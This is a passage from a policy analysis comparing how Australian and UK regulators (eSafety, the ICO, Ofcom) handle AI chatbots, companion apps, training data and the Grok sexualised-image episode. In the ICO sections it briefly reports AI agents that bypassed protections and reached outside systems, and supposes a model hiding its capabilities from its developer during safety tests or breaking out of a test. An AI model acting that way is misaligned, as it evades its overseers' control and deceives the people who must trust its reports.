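In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion. Only 8% had used a companion, which eSafety estimates is about 200,000 children nationally. Most children who talk to AI are therefore using general assistants, and the Commissioner thinks the distinction between assistants and companions is becoming less clear.

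All four companies changed something or promised to after the notices:

- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed the chat function for under-18s.
- Chub AI withdrew from Australia.
- Chai stopped offering free chats with its companions and now requires a subscription, which may put off some children but does not establish anyone's age.
- Nomi promised further age checks.

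Companies made the changes when the codes were about to take effect, so it's hard to separate the effect of the questions from that of the approaching rules. Either way, companies acted before anyone had to pay a fine, as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid would predict.

The Commissioner had by then also used the first-phase standard against AI services. In 2025 she formally warned a British company over its "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, after people had used them on pictures of Australian school students. The company later blocked Australian users. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, tightened its terms of use after eSafety raised concerns about child abuse material.

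In its factsheet, eSafety lists chatbots first among its enforcement priorities for the newer codes in 2026. It promises action against "systemic non-compliance" but names no company. In a press release, it warned companies that it would hold them to account for "failures or foot-dragging". eSafety accepts complaints about possible breaches but will not resolve individual disputes. If a parent reports a disturbing conversation found on a child's phone, the report is only evidence for a case that eSafety may bring.

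### Delay, weak drafts and capture

The second phase at first looks like a clear case of regulatory capture. The companies wrote the rules, obtained several extensions, and then submitted drafts that the regulator judged too weak to register. During the delay, a companion app could hold sexual conversations with children without breaching a code on age-restricted material.

Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, however, requires a consistent turn away from the public interest, and the Commissioner's refusals count heavily against such a finding. She rejected every draft in April 2025, then insisted in June on wider protections for companion chatbots and obtained at least some of them. In the first phase, she overrode industry completely on two sections. Any negotiator would also expect weak opening drafts. The extensions had a plausible public reason too, because Parliament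 had changed the law on children's accounts halfway through the drafting.

But the procedure favoured industry, even with an independent regulator. The Commissioner could threaten to write a standard, but the first phase had shown that a standard might arrive a year later than a code. Both she and the industry associations knew that a regulator who wants children protected soon will sometimes accept an adequate code over a better standard that takes longer.

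The content of the codes may reflect the same pressure. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes them as taking good practice from major platforms and extending it to the rest of the industry. The Commissioner added that the public could be confident the codes reflected what the industry thought "proportionate and feasible". This is a modest ambition for a safety rule, because an industry draft is unlikely to include a feasible measure that no large company has tried.

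Under Stigler's theory, it also matters who bears the burden of compliance. The large companies in DIGI were already doing much of what the codes require, while the small companion services had the most to change, and one of them left the country. None of the four is among the association members that eSafety names. Such a barrier to entry would suit the established firms. But a company with no safety staff whose product talks to children about sex is an obvious target for any child safety regulator, so concern for child safety explains the pattern at least as well.

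By the definition, this was not regulatory capture. The companies gained time and strongly influenced the starting point, but the regulator regained much of its influence over the substance. Outsiders doubted that this was enough. The Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry that examined the search engine code, records that many participants were worried about children's safety online and sceptical of the industry codes.

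### Why the government is replacing the codes

DIGI (2025) called the registration of the codes "a major milestone" and said it showed what industry and government could achieve together. The Commissioner also presented the codes as proof that co-regulation could work. Within a year, the government decided to abandon the co-regulatory arrangement.

The government's case rests largely on an independent review of the Online Safety Act. *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026) summarises the review's findings. It was published by the Office of Impact Analysis, the federal office that oversees assessments of new policies. The review found that the codes and standards had provided important protections but could no longer deal with the scale and complexity of online harm, and it called the code-making process "burdensome and complicated". It preferred a general duty of care, under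 which services must prevent foreseeable harm from their products, because Parliament could not keep amending the law for each new technology.

The review also aimed to avoid safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it follows set rules. Even without a formal safe harbour, a company that meets a detailed code has little reason to do more. Under a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, the company must work out what is needed, and a court can later decide that it did too little.

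The Australian Government responded to the review on 14 April 2026, according to its framework paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). By then, the codes on companion chatbots had been in force for five weeks.

Schedule 3 of the Australian Government's September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would repeal the part of the Act under which industry drafts codes and the Commissioner writes standards. The repeal would take effect when the new duty starts, a year after the bill receives Royal Assent. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), the draft would also replace the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws* likewise describes a one-year transition that incorporates the codes and standards into the duty.

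Both houses of Parliament amended the bill, so the dates depend on the final Act. If the Act keeps the draft's timetable, the codes on companion chatbots will stop applying around the end of 2027. By then they will have been in force for about as long as they took to make.

Statutes usually take longer to make than codes, but this law moved much faster because the government wanted it urgently. The government published the draft on 8 September 2026 and closed consultation two weeks later, less than half the minimum period that the Act requires for an industry code. Parliament passed the bill eleven weeks after the draft appeared, whereas the consultative process for the codes had run for 20 months. This comparison somewhat overstates the statute's speed, because the review and the framework paper came before the draft and companies have a year before the duty applies. The short consultation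 also gave critics little time to respond.

ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate by 36 votes to 23, after a deal with the Greens, and the House by 97 to 43. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador objected that its "vaguely defined" harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech. A code that lists specific measures is less open to this complaint, and that is one advantage of the system Australia is giving up.

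The new law carries a much larger maximum penalty. The government had proposed about A$109 million, and the Greens' amendments raised it to 5% of a company's global revenue, which would be US$5 billion for a company with revenue of US$100 billion. The law also aims to let people sue, which would give families a way to act when the regulator doesn't. The legal academic Tina Popa said the original framework had given people no dedicated right to compensation for harm already done (quoted in So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*).

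### What the new duty asks of chatbots

Under the September draft, anyone responsible for an online service must ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". This depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, what the provider knows or should know about it, and whether the cost of prevention is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Failing to do so is a breach that carries a penalty, so the Commissioner no longer has to give a direction first, although she can still issue warnings and directions.

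The draft's list of online services includes services that let users generate material with AI and share it through other online services. Its definition of harm covers material whether or not a user produced it, so a company can't avoid the definition by arguing that no human wrote the message. One exception protects lawful private communications solely between consenting adults, but it probably doesn't cover an adult's conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not an adult.

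Providers must write a risk assessment at least once a year, and again before any change to the service that could bring new risks. A new version of the underlying model would often be such a change. This may be the most useful provision for AI, because it makes providers assess what an update has made possible, while a code requires particular protections. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, confirms that the law as passed requires annual written assessments.

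The House of Representatives added a rule on AI companions on 28 October 2026, at the suggestion of the independent MP Kate Chaney. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), it covers chatbots that both imitate emotional closeness and lead a child to depend on them instead of on other people. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children may still use chatbots. The amendment fills a gap in the codes, which do not cover companions that are neither sexual nor violent. The rule is narrower than the headlines suggested, because warm replies alone are not enough to trigger it. A regulator would have to show that a chatbot fosters dependence, and a company would have to judge when a homework assistant that remembers a child's worries does so.

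Under a separate power in the draft, the Commissioner could order app stores and search engines to remove a nudify app or website, normally within 24 hours, if its predominant purpose or use is making fake nude images. A general-purpose image model that only occasionally produces such images would not meet that test and would fall under the general duty. The draft would also let the Commissioner test services under false identities and generate material with AI. She could, for example, pose as a thirteen-year-old to see what a companion chatbot writes, without having to rely on the company's answers to a questionnaire.

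The wider list of harms extends the scheme furthest towards general-purpose AI. In the draft, "seriously harmful" material includes instruction for committing a criminal offence, and this applies to adults as well as children. A chatbot that gives a user working instructions for an online fraud could therefore put its provider in breach. After taking the Commissioner's advice, the Minister could add new kinds of harm by legislative instrument. That would be quicker than negotiating a code, but it would also give companies a reason to lobby the Minister.

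Whoever provides the service or has day-to-day control of it would be responsible. A company that offers its own chatbot to the public is clearly responsible. If it only sells access to its model, and another firm builds a companion app on that model, the duty falls mainly on the app's owner, who may know little about how the model works. The duty probably would not apply when a developer uses an unreleased model only within its own business, because that is not an online service to the public.

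## The UK's data protection codes on children and on AI

Australia is about to replace detailed codes with a general duty in statute, while UK data protection law already has both. The duties are in the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) writes codes on how to meet them. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026), a new Information Commission has replaced the ICO but still uses its initials.

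As with any code under the Act, the ICO has to prove a breach of data protection law itself, though it and the courts must take the code into account. The part of the Act headed *The Information Commissioner* (2018) also makes codes admissible as evidence and limits the duty to consider a provision to the time when it was in force. A UK code is therefore weaker than New Zealand's binding biometric code.

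### The Children's Code

The Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, has the longest record. The *Data Protection Act 2018* required the ICO to write it, taking into account children's different needs at different ages and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies then had a year to adapt, the longest transition the Act allowed. Enforcement therefore began more than three years after Parliament passed the Act.

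The code's 15 standards apply to apps, games, social networks and other online services that under-18s are likely to use, including those designed for adults. A company should make the child's best interests a primary consideration in the design. Privacy settings should be high by default, with location tracking and profiling switched off unless the company has a compelling reason. The company should collect only the data it needs for the part of the service the child is using, and should not use design tricks that push children to weaken their settings. It should assess the risks to children in writing, and either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk or apply the standards to everyone.

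The main evidence on the code's effects comes from counts of design changes. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for announced changes to protect children's privacy and safety. He found 128 between 2017 and 2024, 61 of them from Meta. The most in any year was 42 in 2021, when enforcement of the code began. About half (63) altered a default, such as making teenagers' accounts private. Another 37 were tools such as parental controls, and the rest were information or support.

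The timing suggests that the code mattered, but it is weak evidence of how much. The companies chose what to announce, and the count gives a help page the same weight as a change to millions of accounts. Wood also had no comparison group of services not subject to such laws. The EU and the UK were preparing online safety laws during the same period, and he concludes that legislation and regulation in general were driving the changes. He wrote to 50 companies for more information and received eight replies, all partial. The research centre that published the study is a joint project of the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group whose chair, Baroness Kidron, had championed the code in Parliament.

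A separate review filed with Vermont's legislature, *UK Age Appropriate Design Code Assessment* (2024), counted 91 changes on six platforms and described them all as prompted by the code. It also relied on public announcements, so it shares most of these weaknesses.

Wood's centre repeated the exercise for 2024 to 2026 with 70 platforms. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) says that the four largest companies had moved from protective defaults towards parental controls. Wood had already warned that few parents use such controls and that the controls may not work well. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* says that weak enforcement encourages poor practice. Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* accepts that regulation can change what platforms do, but points out that nobody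 yet knows whether the changes make children safer.

In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million, its largest early fine over children's data, for letting children under 13 use the service without their parents' consent and for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data. The fine had little to do with the code, because the conduct ran from 2018 to 2020, before the code came into force.

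The ICO appears to have issued no fines for conduct while the code was in force until February 2026, more than four years after enforcement began. It then fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, about £250,000, and Reddit about £14.5 million. It found that both companies had not checked ages properly, had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13, and had not assessed the risks to children as the law requires. These failures breached the UK GDPR, but each also corresponds to a standard in the code.

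In March 2026, after the fines, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, published an open letter to social media companies, including Meta, Snap and TikTok. The regulators told the companies that they did not design their products with child safety first and must check ages more strictly, according to The Independent's *Watchdogs call on big tech to ‘urgently’ do more to protect children* (2026). Wood had credited three of those companies with many of the changes he counted.

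### Snap's My AI

In 2023 the ICO investigated My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. The chatbot used OpenAI's general-purpose GPT technology to generate replies. Snap, which owns Snapchat, launched it for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to everyone on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) reports that users aged 13 to 17 made up about 35.5% of the chatbot's daily UK users before 19 April. They made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily UK users overall.

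Personal data passed through the system at every step. When a user typed a question, Snap sent it to OpenAI along with the user's earlier questions, an indication of whether the user was aged 13 to 17, the user's city if they had shared their location, and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. Snap checked the reply against a list of terms before showing it. A separate Snap model checked for signs that the user might want to buy something. If there were any, Snap sent the question, the user's age bracket and an identifying number to Microsoft, which supplied an advertisement.

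The UK GDPR requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite these measures, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts the processing.

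Snap finished its first assessment three days before the launch. When the ICO asked to see it, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". The ICO then formally demanded every version, and Snap supplied four complete versions in June. Anthony Collins' *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry* says that even the fourth gave only a cursory assessment of the risks and did not explain how Snap had reached its conclusions.

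On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice about its chatbot, My AI. The ICO's provisional view was that Snap had not properly assessed how generative AI changed its use of data, or the risks of marketing to teenagers and of collecting sensitive information on a large scale. It also thought Snap should have consulted the regulator, because Snap's first four assessments appeared to conclude that a high risk to teenagers remained. The proposed order would have stopped Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment, which in practice would have meant withdrawing the chatbot.

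Snap produced a fifth assessment on 22 November, and the ICO accepted it. This version described the processing in much more detail, covered the risks to users aged 13 to 17 separately, and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them. The ICO also accepted a signed statement that Snap had mistakenly recorded a remaining high risk in the earlier versions. In May 2024, almost 15 months after the launch, the ICO closed the case without an enforcement notice or a fine.

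The ICO's announcement of the result, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), described this as early action and told companies to address the risks of generative AI before bringing products to market. The trade press was less impressed, and Decision Marketing ran the headline *ICO steps up GenAI warning despite Snapchat let off*. The threat of an order did produce a much better assessment, and the ICO said Snap had shown that suitable safeguards were in place. But the law requires the assessment beforehand, and this one came nearly nine months after launch, with teenagers using the chatbot throughout. A company reading the decision could reasonably conclude that it can launch first and complete the assessment later if the regulator objects.

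The decision was also narrow. The ICO made no findings about the rest of Snap's use of data for My AI, and it did not assess whether the chatbot's answers were suitable for a thirteen-year-old. It treated Snap alone as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so it made no findings about OpenAI.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent harm. This objection is weaker for Snap, which wrote the chatbot's instructions, filtered its replies and knew its users' ages, than for a small firm that builds a homework app on a model it cannot inspect.

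### The code on AI and automated decisions

The ICO is now preparing a code on AI. In *Our plan of action*, its programme for 2025/26, it promised a statutory code covering transparency, bias and people's rights to redress. The government made preparing the code a legal duty through regulations. The minister issued them on 16 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State issued Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice)* (2026), and they came into force on 12 May. They passed under the negative procedure, in which regulations become law without a vote unless Parliament objects.

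The AI code must give guidance on using personal data to develop and use AI and to make automated decisions, and part of it must deal with children's data. The government left "AI" undefined so that the ICO could decide what to include. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026) summarises a letter in which the minister, Ian Murray, described such codes as "authoritative, non-binding guidance". That description is correct but omits a court's duty to consider a statutory code, which does not extend to ordinary guidance.

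A panel must review the draft before it goes to Parliament. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) explains that the regulations took national security out of the panel's remit. The code won't apply to the intelligence services' own processing, which has separate rules in the Act. But other organisations can claim national security exemptions from data protection law, and the panel won't be able to comment on how the code treats those claims.

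The ICO's AI code is late. Early in 2026, Slaughter and May expected it that year (*ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*), but by August Arnold & Porter did not expect it to take effect until 2027. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on AI in online advertising, still described the code as forthcoming, along with guidance on automated decisions that the ICO had planned to finish in the summer.

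While the ICO was preparing the code, Parliament changed the law that the code will interpret. The UK GDPR used to prohibit fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless they were based on explicit consent, a contract or specific legal authority. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with a looser rule, which took effect in February 2026. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* describes the change as a shift from prohibition to safeguards. Organisations may now make such decisions on more legal grounds if they tell the people affected, let them challenge the outcome and offer human review. Stricter limits remain for "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnicity and religion.

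According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the safeguards apply only when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. The last condition is the easiest to dispute. Under the ICO's draft guidance, human involvement is meaningful only if a person actively reviews the case before the decision takes effect. Merely signing off the machine's answer is not enough.

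According to Arnold & Porter, the ICO's March 2026 research on recruitment, *Recruitment Rewired*, found that many employers using automated tools were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement and without properly telling candidates, and that several did not know or did not admit they were doing so. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the human review employers said they had was often superficial or inconsistent.

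Much of this practice probably began before February, while the stricter rule still applied. The new Act makes some of it easier to justify, but employers must still inform candidates and offer them a review. Employers judge for themselves whether their staff are meaningfully involved, and the safeguards do not apply if they decide that staff are. Rejected candidates can rarely tell whether anyone read their application. New Zealand's proportionality test has a similar weakness. A clear code would make false claims of human review harder to defend, but only Parliament can restore the old prohibition.

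### Developers and their training data

UK data protection law applies more directly to developers of general-purpose models than New Zealand's biometric code, which probably does not cover training a general model on photographs. Under UK law, the names, messages and pictures of identifiable people in a training set are personal data whatever the model is for, so the developer needs a lawful basis for using them.

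The ICO set up a programme in 2025 to supervise 11 AI developers. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose them by their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. By October 2026 ten of them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed their practices or promised to. The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, adds that the investigation covers Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video.

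This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with persuasion for most companies and an investigation for one. But the ICO also says that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law, and it has raised the problem with the government. By asking for commitments without ordering anyone to stop, it has left an enforcement gap. Regulatory capture is one possible explanation. Another is that no developer can contact everyone whose name appears in billions of web pages, and that strict enforcement could force every leading model out of the UK. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

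### Where personal data stops

The ICO's authority depends on how the *Data Protection Act 2018* defines personal data. The Act's definition is information relating to an identified or identifiable living individual, which covers much of what AI systems do, including collecting web pages for training, inferring a user's health from a conversation, ranking job applicants and letting an agent (an AI system that acts with little human direction) read someone's email. The ICO's position is that a company remains responsible for personal data when an agent processes it.

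On 8 October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence on how they manage agents, partly to inform the new code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists the six themes: data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful processing. Some of the requests would be useful well beyond privacy. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) describes one about logs that record which agent did what and reveal any tampering. A developer could use such logs to investigate an agent that had broken out of a test, even if it had not touched anyone's data. But the ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges".

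A model's ability to break into computers is not personal data. A developer might find, in tests on a simulated network, that a new model can take over a company's systems. If the tests process no personal data, data protection law does not require the developer to report the result, restrict the model or delay its release. If the model later steals a hospital's patient records, the law applies to the hospital's security and to whoever is responsible for the model's use of the records. The law may not apply if the model steals only source code.

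After reports that AI agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. It can ask whether the agents exposed personal information and whether the companies had adequate safeguards for it, but it has no power to decide whether a company should train a model with those abilities. Its advice in June 2026 was for potential victims. *ICO lists five steps to help companies protect themselves* (Hodge, 2026) covers its guidance on defending against AI cyber threats.

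Deception is a harder case, because a chatbot's conversation with a user is usually personal data. A company whose chatbot misleads people about what will happen to their information may breach the rules on fairness and transparency. If the chatbot lies about a product, the ICO would have a much weaker case, and consumer law would be a better basis for action. If a model misleads its own developer during a safety test by hiding what it can do or why it acted, there may be no personal data involved.

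The ICO's authority would extend further if a trained model contained personal data, because storing or distributing the model would then count as processing that data. The ICO has pointed to growing evidence that people can extract training data from models, including email signatures and passwords. If models do contain personal data, the ICO would have a stronger basis for requiring developers to protect the people in the training data. It still could not limit a model's hacking skill on that basis, since a developer could remove every name from the training data without reducing that skill.

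## The UK's online safety codes and AI chatbots

The ICO can act on a chatbot only where it processes personal data. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, can act only if the chatbot belongs to a type of online service the Act covers. Those types come from a policy older than modern chatbots. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the former minister Jeremy Wright recalls that the government produced the white paper behind the Act in 2018 and 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2026 people were using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people both on a social network and in a separate app, but Ofcom could investigate the image-making only on the social network.

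### Three types of service, and a safe route

The Online Safety Act puts duties on user-to-user services, where people share messages, images or other content, on search services, which search more than one website or database, and on services that publish pornography. User-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will come across illegal content on them and take proportionate steps to reduce it. They also have duties to protect children from harmful material. Pornography publishers must use highly effective age checks.

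For user-to-user and search services, Ofcom turns these general duties into codes that list practical measures, such as an easy-to-find complaints process, enough trained moderators, and systems that take illegal content down quickly. A service that adopts the measures a code recommends for a duty counts in law as having met that duty, a protection that ICO codes do not give. A service may take other measures instead, but it must then keep a record and be able to justify its choice.

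The Australian review wanted to avoid safe harbours of this kind. At the Lords committee's session on 3 November 2026, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the children's duties took effect. Nine months is a short time, and the finding could mean that the codes require too little or that some companies were ignoring them.

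According to the law firm Bates Wells, the illegal content duties took effect in March 2025 and the children's codes in July 2025, 17 and 21 months after the Act became law in October 2023.

### When a chatbot is in scope

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot if it fits one of the three types or forms part of a service that does. A company's duties, if any, therefore depend on how it builds its product.

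When users of a social app share pictures drawn by its chatbot with their friends, the app is a user-to-user service, and the Online Safety Act treats the pictures like any photograph that a user uploads. It is less clear how the Act applies when the company's own chatbot posts the content. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls is regulated content at all.

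A chatbot that searches several websites to answer a question about painkillers is a search service, so the Online Safety Act covers what it finds. If it answers the next question in the same conversation from the model alone, the illegal content duties generally don't apply to that reply. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a member of the Lords complains that some firms called generative AI a search service, fully in scope, while others argued the opposite.

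A companion app that only talks privately with one user is outside the Online Safety Act if it doesn't search the web, let users share anything or generate pornography. If it can generate pornographic images, video or audio, its provider must check users' ages but has no duty under the Act to prevent other harmful replies. Text-only sexual conversation does not bring an app into scope, whereas Australia's codes cover companion chatbots that have such conversations with children.

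A company can thus change its legal duties by adding or removing a share button. The government accepts that these duties do not track risk. DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, says in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that two chatbots "that pose a similar risk can have different protections in place". It also points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to spot. On that reasoning, the private companion, which has the fewest duties, may well be the riskiest of the three.

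### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available as a separate service and also had an account on X, Musk's social network. Around the turn of 2026, people used the account to make and share fake images of real people, including children, undressed or in sexual poses.

The best early measure of scale is a study by the research group AI Forensics of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the study found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Sexualised images were clearly common, but the study doesn't show how many were illegal, because a picture of someone in swimwear may be neither fake nor unwanted. It also covered only posts on X, not what people made privately in the separate Grok service.

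Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would mainly examine whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, taken appropriate steps to prevent people in the UK from seeing intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material, removed such content swiftly, and kept children away from pornography. By 15 January, X said it had put measures in place to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

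All of these duties apply to X as a user-to-user service. Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, but announced on 3 February that it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service" (Ofcom, 2026). The illegal content duties did not apply when a user made an image there without a web search and did not share it with other users. The only possible route left under the Act was its rule on age checks for pornography, and Ofcom was still deciding whether to use it. That rule is meant to keep children from seeing such images and would not help the women shown in them.

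CREATe, a university research centre for copyright and technology law, commented that understanding why Ofcom pursued X and not xAI takes more than a superficial knowledge of the Act. The criminal law also had a gap. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already an offence, as was possessing a sexual image of a child, but creating a fake intimate image of an adult became an offence only on 6 February. The ICO, whose powers don't depend on the type of service, opened its own investigation into both companies on 3 February.

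An earlier case shows the same limit. By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Act and issued six fines. One was against an AI "nudification" site, which Ofcom fined for lacking robust age checks, not for making fake nudes.

By October, Ofcom's investigation of X had reached the stage at which Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems, so Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, while continuing to monitor the age checks. Ofcom also disclosed new restrictions on Grok. Reuters had reported that the chatbot still made sexualised images when asked, even when users said the person shown had not consented.

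After nine months, Ofcom had made no finding and imposed no fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X made its first changes within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, which fits Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. But other authorities and the media were also pressing X at the time, and the Reuters findings suggest that the changes were incomplete.

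Ofcom thinks its powers are too slow for cases like this. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Griffiths (2026), explains that Ofcom can start the process of getting a court order to block a site, or cut off its payments, only while the site is breaking its duties. Fines are also hard to recover from overseas sites with no UK assets. He suggests that the committee consider letting Ofcom order interim action in urgent cases.

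### What Parliament enacted

In February 2026 the UK government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties. It used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament. The law firm CMS describes the key amendment as a broad power for the minister to change the Act through secondary legislation to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes wording that would let ministers amend any provision of the Act for that purpose.

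On 18 March the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The offence would have applied directly to developers, whatever type of service they ran. The government preferred to extend the existing regime.

The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists new offences of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, but none for chatbots in general. It says the Act "only lays the groundwork" on chatbots. The Act lets ministers extend the online safety duties to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content in whole or in part, but does not itself place those duties on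 any chatbot.

The same Act also requires services to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report, but the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) shows that this duty covers only user-to-user and search services, the same limit as before. A woman whose picture is circulating on X can use the duty to have it taken down there, but not against the private chatbot that made the picture.

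The government opened a consultation on how to use the power on 8 December 2026, more than seven months after getting it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers are asking how, not whether, to close the gap, and propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom. DCMS says the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year. Until they take effect, the private companion app has no more duties under the Online Safety Act than it had before Grok.

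Ofcom has been updating its codes for the services already in scope. In September Ofcom (2026) told companies that they had a few weeks to introduce protections against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. On 16 November the government laid before Parliament amendments to four codes and a new code on technology that actively looks for illegal content. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), the minister's statement to Parliament, lists the main changes. Services should detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images, match uploads against databases of known abuse and terrorist material, and ban users who generate, share or upload child abuse content.

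The word "generate" would cover a user who makes such images with a chatbot inside a regulated service. The changes don't cover private chatbots, and Ofcom could not have included them. According to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026), Ofcom prepared the changes under section 41 of the Act, which lets it recommend measures only for meeting duties that the Act already imposes.

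### Counting the months

Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records the chair of the Commons science and technology committee saying in Parliament on 12 November 2025 that ministers and Ofcom had given her committee conflicting evidence on whether the Online Safety Act covered generative AI.

| Date | Step | Months since the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | Committee chair reports the conflicting evidence | 0 |
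| 18 December 2025 | Ofcom publishes its explanation of which chatbots are outside the Act | 1 |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens the X investigation | 2 |
| 29 April 2026 | Parliament gives ministers the power to extend the Act | 5½ |
| 8 December 2026 | Government consults on using the power | 13 |
| 26 January 2027 | Consultation closes | 14½ |
| Later in 2027 | Government lays regulations | At least 15 |

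The count favours the government, because the committee had heard the evidence earlier and Ofcom had already explained its view of chatbots in an open letter. Ministers were still doubtful in December 2025. Hersey (2025), in *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, then minister for AI and online safety, told Parliament on 10 December that existing regulation covered AI sector by sector, and asked members to point out any gaps. Eight days later Ofcom published the conditions that put a chatbot outside the Act.

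New codes could add a long delay. Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on additional safety measures followed a consultation that opened on 30 June 2025. Its amendments reached Parliament in November 2026 and face 40 days of scrutiny, then a further 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't take effect before January 2027, more than 18 months after the consultation opened. If a code for AI services took as long, starting once the regulations pass, it would arrive in the second half of 2028. Ofcom may move faster, and the regulations could bring some duties into force before a code is ready.

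Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that eight in 10 children use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

### Did the system adapt?

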